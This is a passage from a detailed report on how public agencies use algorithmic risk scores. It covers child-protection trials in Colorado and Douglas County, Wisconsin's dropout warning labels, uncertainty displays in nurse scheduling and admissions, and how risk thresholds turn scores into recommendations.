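| Staff closed the case | Reduce the recorded harm by an assumed benefit of investigating | Use the harm that hospitals recorded |

The assumption in the top right favours the rule, because it treats every investigation that the rule would skip as useless. The researchers tried a range of values for the assumed benefit in the bottom left. Under realistic values, children did better when teams used the score to decide than under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simulation therefore gives no reason to think that automation would have worked better, though it does not prove that automation would have worked worse.

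A milder policy would leave most decisions to the teams but require an investigation at the top of the scale. When teams could not see the score, children who scored 20 and whose cases were closed went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, harm to such children was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. The teams had apparently identified many of the endangered children themselves, without investigating more of the children who scored 20. This comparison also rests on small numbers (p = 0.07).

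The simulated rule would have widened some gaps between groups by selecting more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families for investigation than the teams did with or without the score. The calculation requires only sorting the children by score and counting who is in the top 30%.

### How firm are the Colorado results?

The trial used a fair method and measured an outcome that matters, but several of its estimates are imprecise. The 21% fall in injuries has a p-value of 0.068, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. When Grimon and Mills combined the hospital visits in other ways, the p-values ranged from about 0.045 to 0.10. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size could be much smaller or larger than 21%.

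The findings on race are the least certain. Only 170 children in the sample, or about 4%, were recorded as Black. When teams could not see the score, they investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children with similar scores. This gap largely disappeared when teams could see the score, but the smallest group in the comparison had only 23 children. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink, by 55% to 82%, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

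The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2022), where economists publish their plans in advance, helps show how free the researchers were to choose measures after seeing the results. Before the trial, they listed injuries among many outcomes. They specified the hospital measures in detail in September 2022, six months after the trial ended but before the records arrived, so they could not have chosen those measures to fit the results. However, the plan did not include the harm index or the comparison of the worst-harmed 1%.

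The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. An abstract for a 2024 American Economic Association conference session, *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, reported a 32% fall in injuries. It also reported that teams with the score investigated more low-risk children and fewer high-risk ones. Grimon and Mills now attribute that odd pattern to their mistaken inclusion of 544 children from overflow meetings where nobody opened the tool. They also withdrew a highly significant result on disparities after tracing it to a problem with a software command. They deserve credit for disclosing both errors, but the changes are a reason to wait for a second trial before relying on the exact figures.

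There was no significant change in new reports about the children, although one might expect fewer reports if fewer children came to harm. Grimon and Mills argue that reports are a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to see the child. Repeat reports from the police, whose reports investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5%, while those from schools rose slightly. Neither change was significant, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

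The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the government $1.25 million in later spending, assuming that about 20 fewer children were maltreated.

### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical constraint, the county's software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Each team of up to three caseworkers, plus a supervisor or administrator as facilitator, had an hour to discuss up to four reports.

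Haim and Vaithianathan's data come from a different county than Grimon and Mills's trial, although the two counties' tools are similar. The trial county had its tool a year earlier, and its teams met in the morning. Black children made up about 4% of the trial sample but 17% of the children in Haim and Vaithianathan's data.

A constraint like this can substitute for randomisation if morning and afternoon cases would otherwise have followed the same trend. Suppose the morning teams' investigation rate was 5 percentage points higher than the afternoon teams' before the launch, and 2 points higher afterwards. The estimated effect of displaying the score would be a fall of 3 points. The original gap would not bias the estimate, as long as nothing else changed it.

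Haim and Vaithianathan analyzed about 130,000 records, each covering one child in one report, and found that access to the score had modest effects. It reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some screened-in cases from a formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. They found no such effects for higher-risk reports, and the effects faded over time even though teams opened the tool more often.

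The evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests. The main tables use only 6,845 of them and estimate the effect of using the tool, which was optional for facilitators. If they tended to open it for puzzling cases, the tables partly compare puzzling cases with easy ones. The paper also states that unreliable timestamps prevented it from separating morning and afternoon meetings across the whole study, which undermines the before-and-after comparison described in its methods. After the launch, teams screened in 48% of cases in the morning and 37% in the afternoon, although the average risk score was the same in both. Without reliable data from before the launch, nobody can tell how much of that gap already existed.

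An appendix uses about 22,800 records to compare cases by whether the score was available, which is closer to a fair test. Access to the score shifted investigations towards high-risk reports and away from those with the very lowest risk, which doesn't quite match the paper's summary. In both analyses, the display had some influence on which families teams investigated, but the families affected were different.

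Rhema Vaithianathan, the second author, develops tools of this kind. She and her colleagues built the one used in the Colorado trial, and she co-leads the research programme that included the trial, though Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers. Her involvement is a reason to want outside replication, although the modest effects in her own study do little to promote such tools.

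### The trial in Douglas County

The recorded meetings in Douglas County were part of a larger experiment. The county introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page about the tool by its developer, the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who did not help build the tool, evaluated it.

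Eiermann and colleagues report that in the trial, staff who could see the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases but no more likely to screen out low-risk ones. This may reflect the same fear of missing a child in danger that researchers suspected in Allegheny. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became slightly shorter, and that the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to the children. Both the pandemic and the researchers' method of randomising disrupted the trial.

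In Douglas County, chance determined whether a team could see risk scores on a given day. This design is easy to run and gives a fair comparison of the decisions made that day. But people often report the same family again, and the next team may see a score when the first did not, or the reverse. If teams can see scores on half of all team-days, a family that starts without a score and comes back twice has a 75% chance of being reviewed with one at least once more. By the end of the year, teams have seen scores for many families in the "no score" group, which shrinks any difference in harm between the groups.

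Randomising by team and day also provides less information than randomising the same number of cases individually. If a strict supervisor happens to lead a team on a day with scores, every case the team handles that day gets both the score and the strict supervisor. Researchers have to treat those cases as a cluster rather than as separate tests, which makes their estimates less precise.

A team that sees scores for some families and not for others on the same morning, as in Colorado, may apply what it learns from the scored families to the rest. Grimon and Mills checked whether control families fared differently on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no sign of this carryover, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

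### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. The two studies with small effects looked mainly at how many families staff investigated and at what level of risk. The Colorado trial also found almost no effect on those measures. Its benefits appeared only in hospital records, which the other studies did not have. Haim and Vaithianathan did look at later reports to the hotline, but their results conflict. One table links use of the tool to a decrease of about 3 percentage points in the share of children with a new report within two years, and another links it to an increase of 5 points.

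Whether the score appears to outperform staff also depends on the outcome used to compare them. Haim and Vaithianathan report that a simulated rule based on the score would have predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did. Developers had trained the model to predict removals, whereas the teams were deciding whether the law and the facts called for an investigation. The teams in Colorado, once they could see the score, did at least as well as the simulated rule when the measure was hospital visits, which developers had not used to train the model.

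A study's length can also affect its results. An evaluation published by Allegheny County (2019) compared decisions before and after the county introduced its tool. With the tool, investigations more often led to further action or a new report within 60 days, a sign that staff were choosing cases that needed attention, but part of this gain later faded. In Colorado, the reduction in harm was similar for children who entered during the first three quarters of the trial, but there was no reduction for those who entered in the last quarter. The records covered hospital visits for only a few months after these late entrants joined, so the effect may not really have declined.

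A fading effect can mean that staff have stopped paying attention to the score. It can also mean that they have learned from it and now judge all cases better, including those shown without a score, which would close the gap between the two groups even though the tool was still helping. These explanations call for opposite responses, and none of these studies can distinguish them. An agency could do so by keeping some teams that never see scores and comparing their decisions with those other teams make on cases shown without a score.

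Team discussion may help explain the success in Colorado. One member may notice what another has missed, and it is harder to defer silently to a score when four colleagues are about to discuss it. Grimon and Mills found that some disadvantaged groups benefited more when teams were larger, but team size was not randomized, and its overall effect was unclear. Discussion alone can't explain why the three counties differ, since all three used teams to make decisions. Because of this teamwork, the findings are a poor guide to what happens when one caseworker reads a score alone. Field trials with judges, who usually decide alone, are a better guide.

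### What to randomise, log and measure

An agency introducing a tool can test the display by phasing it in. Control families get the service they would have had anyway, and the county can extend the score to everyone when the trial ends, as in Colorado. Once every case has a score, the agency has little chance to compare cases with and without one.

The agency should randomise the unit whose outcomes it plans to track. If it wants to know what happens to families, it should assign families and keep each one's status when it returns. This is difficult because households change. In Colorado, a score became available for 80 control children after their family structure changed. An error in the assignment software also overwrote the original status of some families, so Grimon and Mills had to drop 238 children from their analysis. A locked record of each family's first assignment would prevent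 much of this trouble. If an agency only wants to know whether a display speeds up decisions, randomising by team and day may be enough.

The software should calculate a score for every family, even when it hides the score. Otherwise the agency can't compare high-risk families whose scores were shown with those whose scores were hidden. For each case, the agency should log which group the family was in, whether the score loaded, whether anyone opened it, what the screen displayed, and what the team decided and when. In Colorado, teams tried and failed to see the score for 11% of the children in the score group. These children fared about the same as the control group, which fits the idea that seeing the score mattered, but there were too few of them to be sure.

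The agency should compare all cases assigned to show a score with all cases assigned to show none, whether or not staff looked at the score. This understates the effect of seeing a score, but it avoids the problem in Haim and Vaithianathan's main tables, where staff chose which cases to use the score for. It also estimates the effect of displaying scores, which is what managers can decide, since they can't make staff read them.

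If possible, the outcome measure should come from outside the agency, because the number of investigations, and even the number of children removed from home, partly reflects how the agency behaves. A benefits office might have a separate team recheck a random sample of claims without seeing the scores, and a food safety department could do the same with kitchens. The agency should also count the harm to people who turn out to have done nothing wrong, since hospital records do not show the fear and stigma that an unnecessary investigation can cause.

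Detecting a change in a rare outcome takes far more cases than most agencies expect. The county removed only about 3.5% of children in the control group from their homes, so even with 4,681 children, the trial had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. A small county might have to run a trial for years or join with its neighbours to get enough cases.

A trial only tests the differences between the screens it compares. According to its registry entry, the Colorado trial was originally planned with four groups: no tool, a score, an explanation of the risk factors without a score, and both together. The county asked for a simpler design, so the researchers kept only the groups with and without a score. Their result applies to the whole display, including the large number, the chart and the list of scores for each child, and doesn't show which of these a designer should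 keep.

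## How should a risk and its uncertainty be displayed?

Suppose a model estimates a 14% chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years. A designer can display this prediction in at least six ways.

| Display | What the official learns | What the official can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| "14%" | The estimated probability | Whether 14% is unusual |
| "About 1 in 7" | The same probability, as a count of children | Whether 1 in 7 is unusual |
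| "15 out of 20" | How the child ranks among other reported children | The probability |
| "High" | The band the child falls into | The probability, the rank, and where the band starts |
| A dial three-quarters of the way round | A position on a scale | What the two ends of the scale stand for |
| "Investigate" | An action | How high the risk is |

An official who reads "14%" may think that removal is unlikely, while a colleague who sees the dial may think the child is in serious danger. Both have read the screen correctly, because a 14% risk is low on a scale from 0% to 100% but high for a child reported to a hotline. In the Colorado trial, the county removed about 3.5% of the children in the control group.

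Unlike the other five forms, "Investigate" includes a judgement about how much risk justifies action, as do the recommendation tables that some courts use. The official can't see what level of risk someone chose as the threshold.

### What a score of 15 means

Grimon and Mills report that, in the tool used in the Colorado trial, a score of 1 meant a risk of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Risk therefore rises by about 14 percentage points over the fourteen steps from 1 to 15, and by another 34 over the five steps from 15 to 20. Someone who knew what a 20 meant and assumed that risk rises evenly along the scale would read a 15 as 36%, more than twice the true figure.

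The score is a rank, so the risk of removal rises unevenly along the scale. Most reported children have a low risk, so children several steps apart in the lower half may differ by only a percentage point or two. Near the top, one step can mean a large difference, but the scale makes all steps look the same size.

The Colorado screen showed the percentage in the bottom-left corner, much less prominently than the household's highest score. Caseworkers knew that risk did not rise evenly with the score, but the teams appear to have discussed only the score. Their meeting notes would therefore have included the score of 15 but not the percentage, 14%.

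In Douglas County a score of 20 meant a 35% risk, about a quarter lower than the same score meant in the trial county. Eiermann and colleagues point out that the teams there could have used the chart of removal rates beside the score to agree on a level of risk above which any score would be a reason to investigate. They found no team that reasoned this way. The caseworkers may have ignored the chart because the single number was so prominent, or they may have looked at it and found the percentages in the middle of the scale too similar to help.

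Showing the highest score in the household also tends to make large families look riskier than small ones, because each additional child is another chance for a high score. If siblings' scores were unrelated and 5% of all children scored 20, about 19% of four-child families would display a 20, compared with 5% of families with an only child. In practice, siblings' scores are usually close together, so the real difference is much smaller. The list of each child's score lets a team check for this effect, provided that someone reads the list and not just the highest score.

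A rank still helps a supervisor decide which cases come first. The Colorado teams seem to have made better decisions with the score, even though the screen displayed the rank prominently and they ignored the percentage. The trial did not test a screen with the percentage in large type, so nobody knows whether that would have worked better.

### Percentages, frequencies and pictures

*Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) found that clinicians react differently to the same risk when it is written as a percentage rather than a frequency. They thought a psychiatric patient was much more dangerous when the risk of violence was described as "2 out of 10" than when it was described as "20%". They were also more inclined to keep a patient in hospital after reading that 20 out of 100 such patients would be violent than after reading that violence was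 20% likely.

Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind. "20%" describes an abstract property of one patient, whereas "2 out of 10" prompts the reader to picture two people attacking someone. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 experienced clinical psychologists, extends this reasoning. If images are responsible, a vivid description of the violence should make clinicians more cautious even when the number stays the same. By the same reasoning, a score beside a description of a child's earlier injury might alarm a caseworker more than the score alone.

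Designers therefore have no neutral format to choose. If "1 in 7" leads to more investigations than "14%", the percentage may make officials complacent, or the frequency may make them overcautious. The experiments show that the two formats lead to different decisions, but not which decisions are right.

Research on reports to courts has compared a wider range of formats, including categories. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* varied how an expert described a hypothetical defendant's risk to 155 people who had served on criminal juries. It measured how likely they thought a new offence was, which risk category they chose, and what they would do about sentencing and release. The participants responded differently when the figures came without an anchor, or point of reference. Palo Alto University's 2019 summary of research on jurors, *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, advises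 experts to give the risk in several formats, together with a plan for managing it, so that jurors don't overestimate it.

This advice makes sense because categories and probabilities each leave out something readers need. Readers who see only "High" know that the risk is important but have to guess its size, and one may imagine 15% where another imagines 60%. If they see only "14%", they have to decide for themselves whether that is important. Showing both, with the average for comparison, addresses both problems, as in "14%, about four times the average for reported children".

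A juror hears one risk estimate, though, while a hotline supervisor may read dozens a week and learn from experience what kind of case scores 15. There is also little research on professionals. *Communicating violence risk*, a thesis on how judges decide whether to commit people to hospital against their will, lists only four earlier empirical studies of how risk messages affect decisions, the latest from 2006.

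Risk can also be shown with pictures. Medical leaflets often use an icon array, a grid of small figures in which the coloured ones represent the people affected. *A Balancing Act*, a 2025 student working paper by Echeverry, compared icon arrays with a gauge like the one in Allegheny County's screening tool, which has labels for lower, medium and higher risk. Participants read about an ambiguous report of child neglect or abuse, saw a risk score of 57.5 out of 100, and classified the case as low, medium or high risk. The score appeared on a gauge or an icon array, with either a percentage or a text label.

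The display made no detectable difference to how the 225 participants classified the case (p = 0.5). The averages for the four versions ranged from 2.3 to 2.4 on a three-point scale. Participants rated the tool as slightly more useful when they saw a percentage (4.2 out of 5) than a label (3.8 or 3.9). Whether the picture was a gauge or an icon array made little difference.

This is weak evidence in both directions. Of several questions, only the usefulness rating showed a significant difference (p = 0.04), and with that many tests, one such result will sometimes occur by chance. Participants answered an anonymous online survey that paid $5, and Echeverry notes that some may have invented a background in social work to qualify. They also judged only one case, and a display might have no effect on a score near the middle but a large effect on a score of 90.

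The choice of score also shows how much the apparent size of a risk depends on where the scale ends. Echeverry picked 57.5 because it is slightly above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 100. As a probability of removal, it would be higher than the 48% risk for the highest-scoring children in Colorado. On a dial from 0% to 100%, a 48% risk would put the needle just short of the middle, and a 14% risk would barely move it. On a dial from 1 to 20, children with those risks would put the needle at the far end and about three-quarters of the way round, respectively.

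### Wisconsin's three labels

Bands simplify a score further by replacing many values with a few names or colours. The *Early Warning System* from Rhode Island's education department (RIDE), a tool for schools, uses colour-coded "risk bands" for students in grades 6 to 12. Colours are quick to read, which is useful on a list of several hundred names. But a red mark suggests danger and urgency, whatever the probability behind it, and some staff can't tell red from green.

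The best evidence on risk bands comes from Wisconsin, which ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system scored each student in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15) from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of finishing high school on time, so a high score meant a low risk. It also put each student in a low, moderate or high risk band. School staff could log in to see the results, and high school counsellors used them mainly to decide which new students to look at first.

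According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student's risk label depended on the score and its margin of error. The student was high risk if the whole range lay below 78.5, low risk if it lay above 78.5, and moderate risk if it included 78.5. "Moderate" therefore meant that the score was too uncertain to place the student above or below 78.5, which is not what most readers would expect. The invented students below show the effect.

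| Score | Margin of error | Range | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 | 72 to 78 | High risk |
| 79 | 3 | 76 to 82 | Moderate risk |
| 83 | 3 | 80 to 86 | Low risk |
| 75 | 5 | 70 to 80 | Moderate risk |
| 83 | 5 | 78 to 88 | Moderate risk |

A student with a score of 75 moves from high to moderate risk when the margin grows from 3 to 5, even though the estimate has not changed. Something similar happened in 2016–17, when a change of exam made the preliminary predictions less certain, and more students received the moderate label while fewer received the other two. The state advised schools to deal with high-risk students before moderate-risk ones, so students could lose priority because their predictions were less certain.

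The same page also used "moderate" to describe attendance, where it meant that a student had missed between 12.5 and 20 days of school the year before. A counsellor could see "moderate" twice beside one name, once for a medium level of absence and once for an uncertain prediction.

Wisconsin's risk labels did separate students with different chances of graduating on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students and found that nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, as did 83% of those labeled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labeled high risk. Some of the high-risk students may have graduated on time because their schools helped them, so their labels were not necessarily false alarms. But a teacher who sees "high risk" may not realize that most students with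 that label graduate on time.

The number behind the label was also misleading. The state told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students in the past had graduated on time. But the scores consistently understated students' chances, and by more for some groups than others. Among students whose true chance of graduating on time was 80%, white students scored around 35 and other students scored closer to 60. A list sorted from lowest score to highest would put the white students first, although both groups needed help equally.

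Both 35 and 60 are well below 78.5, so these students would all have had the same high-risk label. Here the label hid a difference that was an error in the model. Near the cut-off, the same error could give different labels to students with equal chances. An agency should display a percentage only if it matches how often the outcome occurs, and should check this separately for different groups. The ranking can be roughly right even when the percentages are wrong, as it was in Wisconsin overall, but if scores are wrong by different amounts for different groups, ranking students by them is unfair to one of the groups.

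### Did the label help students?

A cut-off makes it possible to test a label's effect. Students just below the cut-off have almost the same scores as those just above it, but only those below it are labeled high-risk. If the labeled students graduate more often, the label probably prompted their schools to help them.

Perdomo and colleagues made this comparison for 1,888 students near the boundary between moderate and high risk. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, about equal to the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect or done slight harm. For the moderate label compared with the low one, the estimate was a rise of 2.2 points, with an interval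 from −2.7 to 7.1.

The comparison does not measure the effect on students far from the cut-off, who may have gained more or less. It also measures the effect of a label that staff did not have to look at. About two-thirds of districts logged in regularly, but the result for schools that used the system was still inconclusive.

One criticism of the labels is that they identified students without telling schools how to help them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that the state did not systematically record how schools responded. The state had published an action guide and organised training, but the guide was clearer about which students to look at first than about what to do next. Without records of the help students received, nobody could work out which responses were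 effective.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed a label for each student. They found that information about schools and districts alone, such as size, budget and the mix of students, could identify a group just as suitable for extra help, though they caution that this depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and may not apply to a place like New York City. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. Showing a list of struggling schools instead of a list of students with red marks beside their names would direct attention, and perhaps money, to the schools rather than to what is wrong with each student.

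The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction defended the labels by saying they were never meant as verdicts. It compared the system to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that someone should take a closer look. It encouraged schools to combine the score with more recent local information and let them choose their own threshold. The comparison reasonably describes what the label could support, but a mechanic who sees the light can plug in a device that reads out the fault. Wisconsin's counsellors had no equivalent. Their separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results narrowed the search but did not identify a remedy.

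Wisconsin withdrew the data from schools in October 2023. The state's Department of Public Instruction told district administrators in a letter that it was pausing the system to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students. The letter did not mention the labels or the research on them.

### Uncertainty on a nurse manager's screen

A probability already expresses uncertainty about the outcome. If a child has a 14% risk of removal, even a perfect model can't predict whether that child will be removed. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The 14% may also be wrong, because the model was trained on few similar families or because the records are incomplete. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. An official can reduce epistemic uncertainty by making a phone call or checking another record, but can only plan for aleatoric uncertainty.

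When a model forecasts a quantity, such as the number of nurses a ward will need, designers often show both kinds of uncertainty together as a prediction interval. This is a range that, according to the model, has a stated probability, usually 95%, of containing the true value. On a chart, it appears as a shaded band around the forecast line, and a wider band means a less certain forecast.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested such bands with 16 staff at Augsburg University Hospital in Germany. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers who planned shifts, and four were nurses. All 16 used a prototype that forecast demand for care and unplanned staff absences over the next 30 days. Each participant saw a version with only the forecast line, one with a band around the line, and one that also compared last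 month's forecasts with what had happened.

Participants read the forecast itself well but had difficulty reading its uncertainty. When asked which days needed a change to the shift plan, they scored about 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect answer. With the band, the average score was 0.38 for identifying the days on which the forecast of care demand was least uncertain, and 0.31 for the days on which the forecast of absences was most uncertain.

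The usual mistake was to judge uncertainty by the band's height instead of its width. Suppose the forecast for Monday is 8 nurses, with a range from 5 to 11, and Tuesday's is 11, with a range from 10 to 12. Monday's forecast is less certain because its range covers six nurses instead of two, but many participants would have chosen Tuesday as the less certain day because the band is highest there. The mistake persisted even though an information button explained in plain language that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

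The band also made participants less confident in their decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence was 5.00 without it and 3.94 with it. Adding the comparison with last month brought the average to 4.44, which was not significantly different from the average for either of the other versions. Participants always saw that version last, so practice may explain some of the increase, and one participant said the chart was easier the third time.

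A loss of confidence can be useful when a manager trusts an unreliable forecast too much, because the manager might then keep an extra nurse on call. Ideally, confidence would fall on the uncertain days and stay high on the others. Rollwagen and colleagues asked for only one confidence rating per version, so their data can't show whether this happened. But people who can't tell which days are uncertain are unlikely to lose confidence in the right ones. Confidence was also not significantly linked to how well participants did on the tasks.

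Some participants understood the band but saw no use for it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" An experienced planner said that knowing the program was uncertain was not much help, but could see a reason to schedule spare staff when a forecast of absences was very uncertain. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that a screen should display a suggested response of this kind, and that a short warning or a coloured category might work better than a band. They did not test these alternatives, and Wisconsin's "moderate" label shows that a category can also mislead.

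The study was small, took place in one hospital, and used intervals the researchers had made by hand to suit the tasks. Rollwagen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people understood prediction intervals without any explanation and made more confident decisions with them. The difference in results may come from the type of chart or user. The Augsburg participants are the closer match for public agencies, since most were frontline managers doing a version of their own work.

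### The score that another model would have given

A risk score depends on choices that other developers could have made differently, even when the screen shows no uncertainty. Two models trained on slightly different data can predict equally well overall and still give the same person different scores. An official who sees only one score cannot tell whether an equally accurate model would have given a different one.

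In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied whether algorithmic uncertainty affects admissions decisions at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models to predict which applicants the university would admit, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. Admissions officers saw the prediction as a score from 1 to 10, which compared each applicant with the others. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show.

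The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points, and some scores differed by three points or more. The models disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the scale, where decisions tend to be hardest. Displaying a single score, such as "6", therefore made the estimate look much more definite than it was.

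Which score officers saw hardly affected their decisions. When the models disagreed, the admission rate was about 4.4% if officers saw the higher score and 4.0% if they saw the lower one, a difference of 0.42 percentage points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Larger disagreements did not produce a consistent effect either.

The result is reassuring because it rules out officers simply following the score, but it doesn't rule out a modest advantage for applicants who happened to get the more generous model. Lee and colleagues can rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter.

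Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or used it but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Officers could easily resist the score because they also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention. No applicant was accepted or rejected because of a threshold. In a system like Wisconsin's, where a small change in the score could change the label, a disagreement between two models would have more direct consequences.

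### Does showing uncertainty prevent over-reliance?

Designers often justify uncertainty displays by arguing that officials will think harder before following a prediction if they know it may be wrong. The admissions experiment can't test this because officers never saw any sign of uncertainty. The Augsburg study can't settle it either, because it measured understanding and confidence, not whether people followed wrong forecasts.

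Rollwagen and colleagues describe two other studies that do support the claim. In one, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, 17 members of the public estimated house prices with a model's help. Those who saw how uncertain the model was reasoned more carefully and were less likely to rely on it uncritically. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people screened images for skin cancer. When the model's uncertainty was shown as a frequency, participants were better at deciding when to rely on the model and less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their first impression. Their age and familiarity with statistics also affected the results.

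These findings show that uncertainty displays can work, but they come from tasks unlike those in a public agency. A house price is a simple number that involves no judgement about a family, and the study that used it was qualitative and very small. The skin cancer result also depended on the format. Frequencies improved people's use of the advice in that study, but in the research on psychiatric patients they made the same risk seem greater. A frequency display in child protection could have both effects.

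A fall in over-reliance does not by itself show that a display helps. The hypothetical official who followed 76 of a tool's 80 right recommendations and 14 of its 20 wrong ones made 82 right decisions. If a new uncertainty display made this official more doubtful about every recommendation, the official might follow only 10 of the wrong ones but also only 70 of the right ones. Over-reliance would fall from 70% to 50%, but the number of right decisions would also fall, from 82 to 80. If the display instead helped the official pick out doubtful recommendations, so that the official followed 10 of the wrong ones and still followed 76 of the right ones, the number of right decisions would rise to 86.

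To have that effect, the uncertainty has to vary between cases and be greater where the tool is more likely to be wrong. Wisconsin's margin of error did not meet this condition, because it was about 3 points for the vast majority of students. Staff who see "±3" beside nearly every name are reminded that the model is fallible, but they can't tell from it whose score to check. Disagreement between two models, as in the admissions study, varies more from person to person and might be a better signal. A screen could show "between 4 and 7" instead of "6". But admissions officers hardly reacted to a different score, so they might not have reacted to a range either.

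Officials also have to know what to do when a prediction is doubtful or, in the extreme case, missing. Wisconsin left the score blank when a student had too little data, and warned schools that this did not mean the student was safe. In Douglas County, the software calculated scores once a day and had none for reports that arrived after 5 p.m. The teams sometimes guessed what the missing scores would have been.

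Allegheny County found a more practical solution for its housing assessment tool, which scores people's risk of harm to help decide who gets housing first. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes a data quality indicator shown beside each client's score. The indicator is 1 if the person has had an identity number in the county's records for at least 90 days, and 0 if not. When it is 0, staff must do a second assessment, which relies on the client's answers to questions instead of on county records. The developers matched the two scales so that a 10 on either means a similar risk.

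The indicator can detect only that a record is new, not that it is incomplete, so the county added conditions that staff have to check themselves. They must also use the second assessment for anyone who moved to the county within the last 90 days, who has not lived there consistently, or who is fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services. Staff can use it in other cases if they record the reason. The final score is the higher of the two. This protects people whose records understate their risk, but it also gives anyone who has both assessments two chances at a high score, so the decision about who gets the second one affects who is housed first.

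## Should the screen give a risk or recommend an action?

A risk is only a forecast, so a hotline supervisor who sees that a child has a 14% risk of removal from home still has to decide whether that is high enough to investigate. A recommendation gives an answer based on judgements, made in advance, about how bad each kind of mistake would be, what the law permits and what the agency is trying to achieve.

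### One risk, two recommendations

Suppose a model estimates a 14% chance that a child will be seriously harmed if the agency closes the case. The agency might close the case on a child who is then harmed, or it might investigate a family whose child would have been safe anyway. The better choice depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless investigation.

| A missed case is | Average cost of closing | Average cost of investigating | Recommendation |
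|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as bad | 0.14 × 5 = 0.70 | 0.86 × 1 = 0.86 | Close |
| 10 times as bad | 0.14 × 10 = 1.40 | 0.86 × 1 = 0.86 | Investigate |

The same sum gives a general cut-off. If p is the risk, c₁ the loss from a needless action and c₂ the loss from a missed case, then the average loss is p × c₂ from closing the case and (1 − p) × c₁ from investigating it. The two are equal when p = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂), and above that risk the agency should act. If a missed case is 5 times as bad as a needless action, the cut-off is 1/6, or about 17%. If it is 10 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%. A risk of 14% therefore justifies action at a ratio of 10 but not at a ratio of 5.

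Data about families cannot show how bad a missed case is compared with a needless investigation. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, call the choice of threshold a normative matter. An agency's threshold implies a ratio between the two harms, even if the agency has never discussed them. For example, recommending an investigation at any risk above 20% implies that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation.

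The formula also assumes that acting always prevents the harm. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for judges deciding whether to demand cash bail, a deposit that an arrested person must pay to go free before trial. Bail would prevent a new arrest for some people and cause one for others. The rest would be arrested again, or not, whatever the judge did. A risk score estimates only how likely a new arrest is after release without bail, so it cannot identify the people for whom bail would prevent one.

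This can reverse a recommendation. If an investigation prevents only half the harm that would otherwise occur, a missed case that is 10 times as bad counts as only 5 times as bad in the formula. The cut-off rises from 1/11 (about 9%) to 1/6 (about 17%), and the child with a 14% risk falls below it again.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Courts are the best-studied users of recommendations. Dozens of American jurisdictions give the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to judges deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and has a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. The scores depend on the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and do not use race or gender.

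The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning them into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring. These rules reflect local views about costs, so the same scores can lead one county to recommend release and another to recommend cash bail. Judges receive the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation together.

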